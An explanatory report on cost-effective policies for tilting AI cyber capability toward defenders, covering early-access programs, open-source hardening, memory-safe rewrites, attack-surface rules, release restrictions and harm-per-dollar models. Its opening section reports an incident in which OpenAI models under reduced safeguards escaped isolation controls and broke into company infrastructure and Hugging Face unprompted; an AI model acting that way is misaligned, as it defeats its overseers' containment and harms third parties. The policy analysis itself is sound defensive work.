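# Which interventions tilt AI cyber capability toward defense most cheaply

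## The five interventions and the problem they address

Cybersecurity is the protection of computers, networks and data against people who would break into, steal from or damage them. Much of the work concerns vulnerabilities, or flaws, which are mistakes in software or its configuration that an attacker can use. An exploit is a method or program that uses a flaw to break into or damage a system. A patch is a software change that removes a flaw, and it protects only the systems that have it installed. AI models can now find flaws, write exploits and write patches, so the same progress helps both attackers and defenders.

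A 2026 accident at OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, gave some indication of that ability. The company was testing its models' hacking skills with reduced safeguards. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, the models got past the controls meant to isolate them and broke into parts of the company's research infrastructure. They also broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI research, which nobody had told them to attack. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, adds in *The Defender's Window* that the models combined previously unknown flaws with account credentials that had leaked online.

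Governments, companies and foundations can shift the advantage toward cyber defenders in at least five ways. They can give defenders early access to capable models, pay to harden open-source software, rewrite old code in safer languages, order organizations to remove exposed devices, or restrict who may use the strongest models. These measures act at different stages in the life of a security flaw, and different people pay for them.

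### The path of one flaw

In an invented but ordinary case, thousands of products, including a hospital's records system, contain a copy of a free software library that unpacks compressed files. One of the library's routines copies incoming data into a block of memory without checking that the data fit. An attacker who sends the hospital a specially built file can overwrite the neighboring memory and, with enough skill, run their own commands on the machine.

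The path begins when a researcher, a criminal or an AI model discovers a flaw, either by reading the code or by feeding the library malformed files until it crashes. Defenders can give a model direct access to their own code. OpenAI's *Defense Factory*, which describes the company's automated system for finding and fixing flaws, lists this as one of defenders' two structural advantages, along with access to better models than attackers have. Direct access is a real advantage for a company's private code, but the advantage mostly disappears for an open-source library because attackers can read the same source.

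An honest finder then reports the flaw privately to the maintainer, the person who reviews and approves changes to the project, often without pay. The maintainer has to reproduce the flaw, judge how dangerous it is and set aside reports that describe nothing an attacker could use. AI can help sort the reports, but it can also produce many more of them. Brockman writes that OpenAI does not want its tools simply to produce more findings that people have to validate.

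The next step is to patch the flaw. A model can draft the change and a test to confirm that the flaw no longer works, while a person still approves anything consequential. Publishing the patch also helps attackers, because anyone can compare the old and new versions to see what was wrong. AI has shortened attackers' work most visibly at this stage. *National Cyber Resilience in the Age of AI* (Raieste, Grünberg and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Estonian officials, company staff and academics, puts the time between a flaw becoming public and someone exploiting it at days, and in some cases hours, down from months.

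Installation is slower because the maker of the records system must build the new library into its product, test it and ship an update, and the hospital must then find a suitable time for a restart. In *One does not simply defend agentically*, Dave Chismon of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) borrows the security researcher Halvar Flake's maxim that attackers' problems are technical and defenders' problems are political. An attacker needs to know whether an exploit exists and how to avoid detection. The hospital needs several departments and a supplier to agree, and a better model does little to speed that up.

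The slow step matters because it gives attackers time to build an exploit. Suppose the hospital installs patches 30 days after publication. When attackers needed 60 days to build an exploit, the hospital was safe from anyone who started work on publication day. If they now need 2 days, it is exposed for 28. Writing the patch twice as fast does not change that figure, because both periods are counted from publication, although it does shorten the earlier period in which an attacker might find the flaw independently. Cutting installation time to 15 days reduces the exposure to 13.

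Fixing security flaws takes a lot of work, even for a well-equipped organization. In a recent security sprint, OpenAI used its newest cyber models to find, check and fix flaws across the company, and the effort still involved more than 250 people. OpenAI also cautions that a finding marked closed in its records does not prove that anyone independently verified the fix on running systems.

The last step is exploitation, and attackers often need more than one flaw to complete it. Brockman gives a small example from the defender's side. A publicly available OpenAI model examined Brockman's simple, static personal website and found 13 issues in about 15 minutes. They included an insecure version of jQuery (a common web library), an unencrypted connection between two hosting services, and settings that let outsiders forge email from the site's address. Brockman thought many of the 13 were probably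 harmless alone, but an attacker might have combined them with others. The model fixed them in about an hour. The site had one owner, who could approve every change immediately, and few hospitals can approve changes that way.

### Where each intervention acts, and who pays

Early access means giving selected defenders a capable model before the public can use it. It helps them find vulnerabilities and write patches, and its value depends on how many fixes reach running systems before attackers have a comparable model. Anthropic does this through Project Glasswing and OpenAI through Daybreak. The developer subsidizes use or forgoes sales, and the defenders contribute staff time. OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026) announced a $1 billion commitment that covers subsidized access, training, technical support and partnerships. Subsidized access can cost the seller less than its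 face value, so the $1 billion figure is a poor guide to the program's actual cost.

Funding for open-source hardening supports the middle of the path, where a maintainer receives reports, checks them and releases patches. It can pay for audits and also for the maintainer's time, which is scarcer once models produce findings in bulk. Companies, foundations and governments provide the money. Everyone who uses a library benefits, including the great majority who contribute nothing, which is the usual reason to expect this work to be underfunded.

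A memory-safe language, such as Rust, prevents most errors in which a program reads or writes memory it should not. The invented library flaw is an error of this type, so rewriting the library in such a language would remove the flaw before anyone discovered it. The code's owner pays for the rewrite, mainly for engineers' time, and waits longer for the benefit than with the other interventions. A rewrite would not have helped with the leaked credentials in the Hugging Face incident or the careless settings on Brockman's website.

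Governments can also order organizations to shrink their attack surface, meaning all the points where an outsider can try to break into a system. Such an order acts at the end of the path. If the hospital takes an outdated device off the internet, the device's flaws remain, but an outsider can no longer reach them directly. The device's owner pays for the replacement and deals with the disruption, while the government pays mostly for enforcement. The model did something similar on Brockman's site when it removed jQuery instead of updating it.

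Release restrictions are limits, set by a developer or a government, on who may use a model or what they can use it for. They slow attackers in finding flaws and writing exploits. Developers lose revenue, and honest users who fail the vetting or never attempt it lose a tool. Open-weight models limit what restrictions can achieve, because anyone can download their parameters and their developers cannot withdraw or monitor them. Saxe (2026), in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*, argues that attackers will avoid closed models even without restrictions, because dedicated teams would watch and block them there, so the restrictions fall mainly on defenders.

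Early access and release restriction are hard to separate in practice. When OpenAI began releasing its cyber capabilities only to trusted defenders earlier in 2026, it did both at once. The developers also differ over how widely to grant access. Help Net Security's *Time to keep up with AI-driven attacks is narrowing, OpenAI says* (2026) contrasted OpenAI's plan to expand access with Anthropic's tighter control. A fair comparison requires separate estimates of what defenders gain from having the model and what attackers lose from not having it.

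### The defenders' window

Much of the urgency behind these proposals comes from the claim that defenders hold a temporary lead and must use it before strong offensive capability spreads. On August 27, 2026, more than 100 companies and organizations endorsed this claim in OpenAI's open letter, *A call for collective action on cyber defense*. They warned that AI-enabled attacks would become far more widespread and sophisticated in the coming months, with hospitals and water treatment plants among the targets. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) summarized the letter as a warning that organizations have only months to prepare.

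The signatories address four groups. They want every organization to treat defense as urgently as a live incident and to fix its most dangerous weaknesses, using substitute protections where a patch would interrupt essential services. They ask security companies to test defenses against frontier models and help operators of critical infrastructure install the tools. Their requests to governments include funding services that lack staff or budget, expanding trusted access programs faster, and imposing consequences on attackers. They ask AI developers to provide access, money, training and hands-on support. The letter emphasizes early access more than help for open-source maintainers. It does not mention memory-safe languages, and its closest reference to restricting releases is the phrase "responsible model access".

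OpenAI followed on October 21 with its blueprint for empowering cyber defenders, which describes the Hugging Face incident. The blueprint is the second part of a three-part program. The first part covers transparency and testing for AI developers, and the third covers the pace of AI development. The blueprint also extends OpenAI's April action plan, *Cybersecurity in the Intelligence Age* (2026). It goes further than the letter by asking governments to legally require developers, the services that host models, the organizations that build products on them, and users to secure the systems they control. It also names older problems, such as insecure software, weak access controls and underfunded maintenance.

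*EFF's AI Cybersecurity Policy Framework* (McKinney and Python, 2026), written for the digital-rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation, treats the recent incidents more as a failure of ordinary care than as a sign of a new era. It argues that basic precautions during testing would likely have prevented the breaches, and that the developers discovered most of them long afterward because their monitoring was poor. If that is right, better test procedures at the developers themselves would be some of the cheapest protection available, and none of the five interventions directly covers them.

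The length of the window is uncertain. Brockman wrote in August that open-weight models were only a few months behind the frontier in cyber capability, and he expected another strong one by the end of that month. Saxe, who opposes restrictions, gives the same lag, which makes the estimate somewhat more credible because the two want different policies. But OpenAI still described the window as open when it announced the blueprint in October. It defines the window as the time before advanced offensive capabilities become "widely available" and gives no threshold for deciding when it has closed. The company's diagram in *Defense Factory* does not provide one either, since OpenAI labels the curves as illustrations and not as measurements or forecasts.

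That diagram shows the lead as the gap between the defenses organizations have deployed and the capability that is widely available. Deployed defense stays flat until an organization adopts continuous AI-driven repair, then climbs and keeps pace with the frontier. If this picture is right, a hospital that has not changed its practices gets little from a better model elsewhere, while an organization that keeps up could hold its lead indefinitely, even though the word "window" suggests a temporary one.

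This picture may be wrong in either direction. Sasha Baker, OpenAI's head of national security policy, told Help Net Security that malicious groups do not need the most advanced models to do real harm and that capable mid-tier systems already help them, so the window for that sort of attack may have closed some time ago. The *International AI Safety Report* by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) likewise found growing evidence of AI use in real attacks, drawn from AI companies' own security analyses. Saxe, on the other hand, notes that AI tools for deceiving people have been widely available for a few years without transforming what attackers do, so criminals, too, can have access to a capability without using it effectively.

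Many of the signatories would also gain customers from a public surge in spending on AI-powered defense. Otto (2026), in *100-plus companies call for ‘global surge’ in AI-powered cyber defense*, lists the AI developers OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, along with the security firms CrowdStrike, Palo Alto Networks and Proofpoint. Seventeen days before the letter, OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) had announced an expanded program to build its models into security firms' products. Sales do not explain every signature, though. Capital One, Mastercard and Visa also signed, and TechInformed's *OpenAI and 150 tech firms sign letter urging wider defensive AI access* counts major banks in a list that later passed 150, even though banks buy far more security than they sell. The commercial interest does not make the warning false, but it is a reason to want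 evidence from other sources on how much the recommended products achieve.

### Which side AI favors, and what the next dollar buys

Raieste and colleagues hold that AI has turned the economics of cyber conflict against defenders, while Brockman thinks AI may eventually favor them fundamentally. The choice of policies depends less on who is right than one might expect.

In *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, Lohn (2025) collected nine arguments from the literature that cyber conflict favors offense and nine that it favors defense. Lohn added 48 propositions about the character of such conflict and asked how AI might change each. This produced 44 expected effects, which Lohn calls preliminary, but no overall verdict. That is partly because "balance" can refer to several things: how tempting it is to attack, how much each side spends, how much damage follows, how far a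 weak state can threaten a strong one, or how much inconvenience people accept to stay safe. These can move in opposite directions. If a country suffers fewer break-ins because it spends three times as much preventing them, it is not obvious which side has gained. Spending is an especially unreliable measure because published cost estimates for offensive operations differ by a factor of a million.

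Lohn concludes that wherever the balance between attack and defense lies, the aim is to push it further toward defense. For someone with a budget, the question is how much harm one more dollar would avert. For example, if AI raised a country's yearly cyber losses from $10 billion to $15 billion (invented figures), it would have favored attackers as measured by damage. A $10 million program that averted $50 million of those losses would still be a better purchase than one that cost the same and averted $20 million. If AI had instead cut losses to $8 billion, the better purchase would still be whichever program averted more of the remaining losses.

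The answer also depends on who receives the help. Lohn observes that large banks and technology firms can pay for skilled teams to watch their networks around the clock, while smaller organizations cannot. An extra dollar may therefore do more at a water utility than at a bank, if someone at the utility has the time and authority to act on what a model finds. Attackers also adapt by choosing different targets, and they need only one way in, so closing a single route prevents less harm than past losses through that route would suggest.

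Advocates seldom put their proposals in this form. Saxe argues about restrictions on models, and the August letter lists many proposals without giving their costs or ranking them. It suggests that security companies measure progress by the number of organizations protected, how quickly defenders contain attacks, and whether fixes work. Those measures would be useful, but calculating harm averted per dollar from them requires an estimate of what attackers would otherwise have done.

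## How to estimate the harm an intervention prevents

Harm averted per dollar gives the five interventions a common measure, but nobody can observe the losses an intervention prevented. An analyst can estimate them by starting with total losses and narrowing that total, one factor at a time, to the part the intervention would prevent.

### The calculation

The estimate starts with baseline harm (H), the yearly losses from cyberattacks expected without the intervention. The share addressed (s) is the fraction of those losses that pass through the weakness the intervention targets. The reduction achieved (r) is the fraction of that share that the intervention removes in practice, allowing for people who never install the patch or replace the device. Substitution (σ, sigma) is the fraction of the blocked harm that returns because attackers switch to another route or victim. The delay (D) is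 the time between the decision and when systems in use become safer, after which the benefit lasts for some number of years (T). The cost (C) includes everything that anyone spends or gives up because of the intervention.

Harm averted = H × s × r × (1 − σ) × T

Benefit per dollar = harm averted ÷ C

To see how the factors combine, suppose baseline harm is $100 billion a year, and a $100 million program targets flaws responsible for 10% of it, or $10 billion. The program eliminates 20% of that, or $2 billion, but attackers still cause half of that $2 billion in other ways. If the effect lasts one year, the program prevents $1 billion in harm, 10 times its cost.

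If the program removes only 1% of the $10 billion and nothing else changes, it blocks $100 million. Half of that returns, so the program averts $50 million, or half its cost. It would break even at a 2% reduction. Two people who agree on every other number could therefore still disagree about whether to fund the program, because only one of them expects maintainers and hospitals to act on its findings.

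Small errors in the substitution rate σ matter most when attackers have good alternatives. Raising σ from 10% to 50% cuts the benefit by a little less than half, while raising it from just 90% to 95% halves the benefit.

Delay reduces the harm an intervention prevents because most benefits expire. Software goes out of use, and attackers change their methods. If the program in the example would be useless three years after the decision to fund it, it would avert $2.5 billion of harm if it took effect after six months, but only $500 million if it took effect after two and a half years. A long planning horizon favors slow but lasting measures, such as rewriting a library in a safer language, so the choice of horizon affects how interventions rank.

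An analyst cannot add up the formula's estimates for several measures. If two programs each remove 20% of the same $10 billion in harm, the second acts on only the remaining $8 billion, so together they remove 36%, not 40%. The result is also an average over the entire budget. The next dollar usually achieves less than the average dollar because a sensible program fixes the worst problems first.

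It helps to know whether someone measured a number, inferred it from related data or assumed it. Measured values of r are rare, but one comes from the Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3), the FBI office that collects victims' reports. According to the news site Security Point Break (2026), an IC3 team that tries to stop fraudulent transfers handled 3,900 incidents in 2025, in which thieves tried to take $1.16 billion. The team froze $679 million, or 58%. The FBI could calculate this because both amounts were visible in bank records. Nobody has a comparable record of the break-ins that a patched flaw would have allowed, so estimates of r for software usually come from indirect evidence, such as patching rates, or from judgment.

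### Estimates of baseline harm

If all five interventions face the same baseline, doubling H doubles every benefit and leaves the ranking unchanged. H still determines whether any of them is worth its cost. It also affects s, because s is a share of H.

Help Net Security's *Cybercrime losses break the $20 billion mark* (2026) puts losses reported to the FBI for 2025 at $20.877 billion, up 26% in a year, and attributes $17.7 billion (85%) to fraud. IC3 (2026) lists 72,984 complaints about investment schemes, with losses of $8.6 billion. Business email compromise, in which a criminal poses as a colleague or supplier to redirect a payment, accounted for another $3 billion. In many of these cases the victim sends the money voluntarily, so a patch would not have prevented the loss. If none of the fraud depended on software flaws, a program to fix flaws could address at most 15% of the total, or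 about $3.2 billion.

That $3.2 billion is almost certainly too low. As the cybersecurity news site CyberScoop points out, the FBI's figures include only incidents reported to it, and an unknown number of victims never report. Companies also have reasons to keep quiet about a breach, and they cannot report one they have not noticed.

Victims who do report often leave out most of the damage. The FBI received 3,611 complaints in 2025 about ransomware, in which attackers encrypt a victim's files or threaten to publish stolen ones unless they are paid. Reported losses totaled $32.3 million, or about $9,000 per complaint. Security Point Break notes that the FBI itself warns that many victims omit downtime, lost business and repairs. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) estimates that a successful attack on a small or medium-sized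 company costs $815,000 on average, including $650,000 for recovery. At that average, the 3,611 complaints would represent $2.9 billion, about 90 times the reported losses. The comparison is rough, because not every complaint came from a company of that size or followed a successful attack, but those differences don't easily explain such a large gap. The paper also cites an estimate by Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency, that ransom payments alone reached $813 million worldwide in 2024.

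Global estimates of the damage from cybercrime are much higher than the FBI's figures and much less certain. They cover far more countries and can include indirect losses such as interrupted production and damaged reputations. Murray and colleagues put the damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars, but the title of the magazine article they cite for that figure gives a range of $1.2 trillion to $1.5 trillion for 2025. The $100 billion in the invented example falls between the FBI's figures and the global estimates, but no source establishes it as the right number.

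Losses also fluctuate from year to year. Murray and colleagues use surveys by the security company Sophos, in which the average ransom payment fell from $2 million to $1 million in a single year. A program that started that year could have appeared to halve ransom payments even if it had no effect. To estimate its effect, an analyst would need to compare similar organizations with and without the program.

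### Rare disasters and averages

Insurers' catastrophe scenarios estimate the damage from a single extreme event, such as the failure of a large cloud provider or an attack on a payments network. Because H is a yearly expectation, an analyst must multiply that damage by the event's yearly probability before adding it to H. For example, a hypothetical $1 trillion disaster with a 1% chance each year would add $10 billion to H.

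A ten-year historical record would probably show none of that $10 billion. An event with a 1% chance of happening each year has about a 90% chance (0.99^10) of not happening in ten years. About nine in ten analysts who each studied a different ten-year record would therefore see no sign of the $10 billion, and the rest would greatly overestimate it.

Statisticians call losses heavy-tailed when rare, very large events account for much of the total. Ordinary ransomware already fits this pattern to some degree. In Sophos figures for 2023, cited by Murray and colleagues, the mean ransom demand for companies with revenue of $10 million to $50 million was $1.7 million, while the median was $330,000, about one-fifth of the mean.

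A mean can also make two different programs look identical. Suppose one program prevents $1 billion of routine ransomware losses every year, while a second removes a 1% yearly chance of a $100 billion disaster. If they cost the same, they have the same expected benefit per dollar. Yet in 99 years out of 100 the second program would appear to have achieved nothing, and its budget would be hard to defend. A government that could not easily absorb a $100 billion loss might still prefer the second program. For this reason, Murray and colleagues suggest that decision-makers may want to know the probability that harm exceeds a given amount as well as the expected harm.

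### A quantitative model of AI misuse

In December 2025, Murray and colleagues, including researchers at SaferAI, published one of the few models that connect what AI can do with losses in dollars. They built nine scenarios, each combining a type of attacker, target and method. The attackers range from amateurs to the best-resourced government units. They favored combinations that were common in the past or in which they expected AI to help, and they counted only economic harm.

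| Scenario | Attacker | Method | Expected losses with AI of October 2025, compared with no useful AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invoice fraud | An amateur | Phishing, then altering a real invoice | Higher (largest increase) |
| Data theft | One to three criminals | Logging in with purchased passwords, then extortion | Higher |
| Sale of access | One to three criminals | Phishing that installs password-stealing software | Higher |
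| Denial of service | About ten professionals | Flooding a service with traffic | Higher |
| Ransomware, smaller company | About ten professionals | Exploiting a flaw in a web application | Higher |
| Ransomware, large company | About ten professionals | Exploiting a flaw in a web application | Lower |
| Sabotage, regional electric utility | A highly capable institution, such as a state hacking unit | Moving from office computers to control systems | Higher |
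| Sabotage, major electric utility | A highly capable institution, such as a state hacking unit | Moving from office computers to control systems | Higher |
| Espionage | A leading state's top unit | Malware that rewrites itself to avoid detection | Lower |

For each scenario, they multiplied four factors: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the probability that an attempt succeeds, and the damage a successful attempt causes. To estimate the probability, they divided an attack into steps using MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalog of attackers' tactics. They assumed that every included step must succeed, so they multiplied the steps' probabilities, each estimated on the condition that the previous step had succeeded.

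Their baseline for ransomware against smaller companies, which assumes that AI gives attackers no meaningful help, shows how much judgment this takes. They started with about 700 affiliates, criminals who rent ransomware from its developers, and assumed that roughly 200 were ten-person teams. They then kept only the teams that attack companies of this size (40%), both steal and encrypt data (40% of those), and get in through a software flaw (29% of those), which left about 10 teams. With 200 attempts per team each year, a 6.4% success rate and about $0.8 million in damage per success, the expected loss is $102 million a year.

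Several of these numbers are uncertain. Sources differed on what share of gangs both steal and encrypt data, and Murray and colleagues used 40% because it was the easiest published figure to work with. Their plausible range for the number of teams is 1 to 40. As a check, they extrapolated the scenario's ransom income to all affiliates and got about $600 million a year, reasonably close to Chainalysis's $813 million. The check assumes that every criminal earns about the same, so it supports little more than the order of magnitude.

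The baseline is still useful for estimating s and r. In the Sophos data, exploited flaws were the root cause of 29% of ransomware incidents at companies with 100 to 250 employees, so a program that fixes flaws addresses roughly that share. Stolen passwords caused 30%, so attackers would have an obvious alternative. Murray and colleagues found no shortage of potential victims among the world's smaller companies. Gangs are limited by their members' working time. Murray and colleagues also cite a British government estimate that 10% of devices may still lack a patch four months after its release. If that 10% is enough to keep every gang busy, patching the other 90% protects the companies that do it but may barely reduce the total number of attacks.

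To estimate how AI changes the baseline, Murray and colleagues approached 43 cybersecurity experts, nine of whom took part. The experts saw tasks of increasing difficulty from two tests of AI hacking ability: Cybench, which has 40 competition puzzles, and BountyBench, which has 40 real flaws for which companies had paid rewards. For each task, the experts assumed that attackers had a model able to solve it and estimated each factor again. They gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence in that range. They then discussed their disagreements in a workshop and answered again.

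Each expert had to make 50 estimates per round, which was slow, so the human panel covered only the ransomware scenario for smaller companies. For the other eight scenarios, the researchers prompted an AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to answer as five different experts, and one human expert looked for implausible answers. A computer then drew random values from each expert's ranges many thousands of times and multiplied each set to produce a distribution of possible losses for each scenario.

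Murray and colleagues separate three ways in which AI can help attackers, which they call uplift:

- Efficacy uplift is an increase in the probability that an attack succeeds. AI of October 2025 raised it in seven scenarios, all except data theft and espionage.
- Volume uplift is an increase in the total number of attacks, because there are more attackers or each one attacks more often. It was largest for invoice fraud and data theft.
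- Target uplift is a shift toward larger, richer or better-defended victims. The ransomware scenarios gave no clear sign of it. The number of attackers going after major electric utilities rose faster than the number going after regional ones, but successful attacks increased more at the regional ones.

None of the four factors explained most of the increase across the scenarios. This suggests that a defense aimed at only one of them, for example the success rate, would leave much of AI's contribution in place. Expected losses rose again when the researchers assumed a stronger model that could solve every task in Cybench and BountyBench. The best results in October 2025 were 55% and 12.5%, respectively. The stronger model is probably the better guide to current risk, given that OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in 2026.

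The ranges are wide. For ransomware against smaller companies, the simulated experts' most likely figure for yearly losses with October 2025 AI was $103 million, but their 5th and 95th percentiles were $8.8 million and $1.75 billion, a 200-fold difference. The top 5% of that distribution alone adds at least $87 million to the mean (5% of $1.75 billion). These ranges cover only uncertainty about average yearly harm, and including the variation between good and bad years would widen them further.

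The simulated experts probably understated the risk. On the scenario they shared with the human panel, the two groups gave similar probabilities of success, but the simulated experts' estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. The human panel's estimate of the total increase could be more than ten times as large as the simulated experts' estimate.

The lower loss estimates for espionage and large-company ransomware are also doubtful. The simulated experts reasoned that AI tools of the time would mostly get in the way of skilled attackers, but they also gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline. Removing a long upper tail lowers the mean whether or not AI helps anyone, so part of the apparent improvement comes from the method.

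Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions. The most important gap for comparing interventions is that they did not model defenders' responses, so their results show how much attackers gain from AI but not how much any intervention would reduce that gain. They also assumed that attackers have full use of the AI model. They propose adding the probability that an attacker obtains such access, which is needed to estimate the value of a release restriction. They did not model entirely new kinds of attack or estimate extreme damage separately.

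### What one company should spend

A hospital or manufacturer choosing its own security budget faces a narrower problem. Lawrence Gordon and Martin Loeb of the University of Maryland published the standard model for it in 2002. In the version given in *Coordination in Network Security Games* (Lelarge, 2012), a breach would cost the company L and has probability v if the company spends nothing more on protection, so its expected loss is vL. Spending x lowers the probability to p(x), and the company chooses x to minimize the sum of its spending and remaining expected loss, x + L × p(x). It should keep spending until the last dollar reduces the expected loss by one dollar.

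Gordon and Loeb showed that, for two broad families of p(x), the best budget never exceeds 1/e (about 37%) of the original expected loss. Suppose a company expects to lose $1 million, and every $368,000 it spends cuts the probability of a breach to 37% of its previous level (invented figures). Its best budget is $368,000, which leaves an expected loss of $368,000. Spending the same amount again would avert only about $233,000 more. The best budget would be smaller if protection were cheaper, because the company would need less money to reach a good level of safety, and also if protection were more expensive, because the company would stop spending sooner.

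Lelarge proved the bound for a wider class of cases. The proof assumes the company is risk-neutral, meaning it cares only about average outcomes. It also assumes the breach probability is log-convex in spending, meaning each extra dollar removes no larger a fraction of the remaining risk than the dollar before it. *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity* (2022) notes that both of Gordon and Loeb's families are log-convex. Lelarge gives a reason to expect log-convexity more generally. If protections work independently and a company buys the most cost-effective ones first, later purchases remove smaller fractions of the remaining risk.

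To prove that the best budget is at most 1/e of the original expected loss, let R be the expected loss that remains at that budget, and let k be the budget divided by R. At that point, one more dollar removes a fraction 1/R of the remaining expected loss, and every earlier dollar removed at least as large a fraction of the loss remaining when it was spent. The original expected loss must therefore have been at least R × e^k. Since the budget is kR, it is at most k/e^k of the original loss, and k/e^k is largest when k equals 1, where it equals 1/e.

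The condition fails when protection comes in large, indivisible pieces. If replacing an outdated device costs $900,000 and eliminates a $1 million expected loss, while spending any less achieves nothing, the company should spend the full $900,000, or 90% of the expected loss. The same can be true of rewriting a program, since a half-finished rewrite may protect nobody. The bound also assumes risk neutrality, so a company that one breach could bankrupt could sensibly spend more than it allows. The 37% figure is a ceiling only in certain cases, and it is a poor budget target.

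In one of Gordon and Loeb's two families, the best security budget is zero for systems that are already very safe. It is also zero for extremely vulnerable systems, because protecting them costs more than it saves. A hospital with severely outdated equipment that considers only its own costs and losses might therefore be acting rationally if it spent nothing on security.

Gordon and Loeb treated the threat as fixed. *A stochastic Gordon-Loeb model for optimal cybersecurity investment under clustered attacks* (2025) extends their approach to attacks that arrive in bursts. In *The Adversarial Discount*, Bono (2026) adds an attacker who responds to the defense. The more AI-based defense an organization deploys, the more an attacker gains from learning to evade it, so each unit of defense loses some of its effect. Bono argues that a defender should therefore invest more than under the original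 model. For the same reason, the reduction r measured in a trial may shrink once attackers have had time to adapt.

### When other people bear the losses

A company that follows the Gordon–Loeb rule can still spend too little for society. Suppose a breach at a hospital has an expected cost of $1 million to the hospital and $4 million to patients, suppliers and neighboring hospitals that take its emergency cases. The rule caps the hospital's spending at $368,000, but the cap would be $1.84 million if it were based on the full $5 million. *The Cost of Malicious Cyber Activity to the U.S. Economy* (White House Council of Economic Advisers, 2018) warned that such costs to outsiders, which economists call externalities, can make underinvestment rational for private companies, and that spillovers from critical infrastructure are especially large.

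Lelarge analyzed this problem for attacks that spread through a network. A company that protects its computers also makes everyone connected to them a little safer, but it is not paid for that benefit, so it buys too little protection. In some cases, a company has less reason to invest as more of its neighbors protect themselves, because they have already reduced its risk. In others, protection becomes worthwhile only once enough neighbors have it, so all may wait for the others and remain unprotected. In this model, the result was always inefficient when companies decided separately. A subsidy or legal requirement can address both problems, though the model does not show how large the subsidy or how strict the requirement should be.

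Bono conjectures that when attackers choose their victims, companies may spend too much on private defenses, because part of the benefit to each company is that attackers target someone else instead. Companies may also spend too little on shared detection, such as pooling signs of an attack so that others recognize it sooner. Bono bases this conjecture on the model's structure and has not derived it formally for many defenders.

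The redirected attacks are a form of substitution. A hospital that drives a gang to the next town has avoided its own loss and can reasonably treat σ as zero, but for the country as a whole σ may be close to 100%. If a government judged a subsidy by the records of the hospitals that received it, it could therefore see a sharp fall in break-ins even if total losses had hardly changed.

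## Early access for defenders: Project Glasswing and Daybreak

Early access is the quickest of the five interventions to start, because the model already exists and its developer only has to decide who may use it. Choosing those users well is harder. *Asymmetry by Design*, a 2025 proposal, offers a method for doing so. It calls the strategy differential access, which means shaping access to a model's hacking abilities so that defenders gain more than attackers. It describes three approaches, for models of increasing risk:

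- **Promote access:** the developer opens the model to everyone, or uses subsidies and practical help to get particular defenders to adopt it.
- **Manage access:** the developer checks who its users are, gives them different abilities according to their work, and monitors what they do.
- **Deny by default:** the developer admits only a few defenders, after strict vetting, and watches their use continuously.

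Despite its name, deny by default still gives some defenders access to the model. The proposal's reasoning is that attackers may steal a strong model, build one or wait for an open equivalent, and defenders who have never used such a tool would then be badly exposed.

The proposal rates defenders by how well they could use and guard the model, and by how much other people depend on them. Keystone defenders, such as major software suppliers, score highly on both. Low-maturity critical actors, such as many hospitals, provide essential services but lack the skills to run a powerful model safely. Lower-criticality force multipliers, such as independent researchers, matter less individually but can improve many other people's security.

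A developer following the method would first assess what the model can do for attackers and defenders, then set a goal, such as fewer flaws in widely used libraries. It would next pick defenders who can help meet that goal, and finally choose an approach. The approach can differ between users of the same model. A software supplier might get the model itself, while a hospital gets a service that uses the model to test its network. If open models can already do the same work, the proposal favors promoting access, since a restriction would mostly hold back defenders.

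### Nine weeks, or about a year

Anthropic began its early-access program on April 7, 2026. *Project Glasswing* (2026) announced that Claude Mythos Preview, a model the company would not release to the public, would go to 11 outside launch partners, including Microsoft, Apple, Google, Cisco, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits and donated $4 million to open-source security organizations. In the proposal's terms, the program was close to deny by default, with keystone defenders first. A few unauthorized users reportedly got into the model despite the controls on the day of the announcement.

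If the head start ended when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a public model of the same class, on June 9, it lasted nine weeks from the launch. Anthropic put the average time to patch a serious flaw at two weeks, and by convention the finder then waits about 45 days before publishing details, so that users can update. Those two steps take about 59 of the 63 days, leaving only about four to find, check and report the flaw. Many partners had more time because they had used the model for several weeks before the launch.

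However, Fable 5 blocks most cyber work, so its release did not give attackers the capabilities the partners had. A better end point for the defenders' head start is the release of a comparable model without such safeguards. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), published on June 2, predicted that many other developers would have models of this class within 6 to 12 months and might release them without safeguards. That implies a head start of roughly 8 to 14 months, counted from April. Brockman and Saxe give a shorter lag for open-weight models, which would reduce the head start.

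Defenders also lost some of that time. On June 12 the US government barred non-US nationals from Fable 5 and from Mythos 5, the restricted version of the same model. Anthropic responded by withdrawing both models from all customers, and general access did not return until July 1. A defender who builds a security process around one supplier's restricted model risks a similar loss of access.

Access widened in stages. The June 2 expansion added about 150 organizations in more than 15 countries, including providers of power, water and healthcare. In August, Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) described a less direct route, in which security companies build the model into their products. Customers of these products receive suggested patches or alerts but cannot ask the model for an exploit.

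Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) introduced three access tiers on October 6. Individuals, including independent researchers and open-source maintainers, can apply for Defense Access. Organizations that use Anthropic's programming interface or enterprise plan can also apply for Red Team Access, which is for people who test defenses by attacking them, or Specialized Access, which existing Glasswing members receive. In six months, the program had moved from something like denying access by default to managing it.

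### From found to fixed

Project Glasswing is best known for the number of flaws it has found. In the *Project Glasswing* (2026) update of May 22, Anthropic said its partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws in about a month. Cloudflare, which runs a large share of the internet's traffic infrastructure, found 400 of them. By October, the project had helped uncover more than 100,000 flaws, according to Reuters' *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* (2026). Neither total shows how many the partners fixed.

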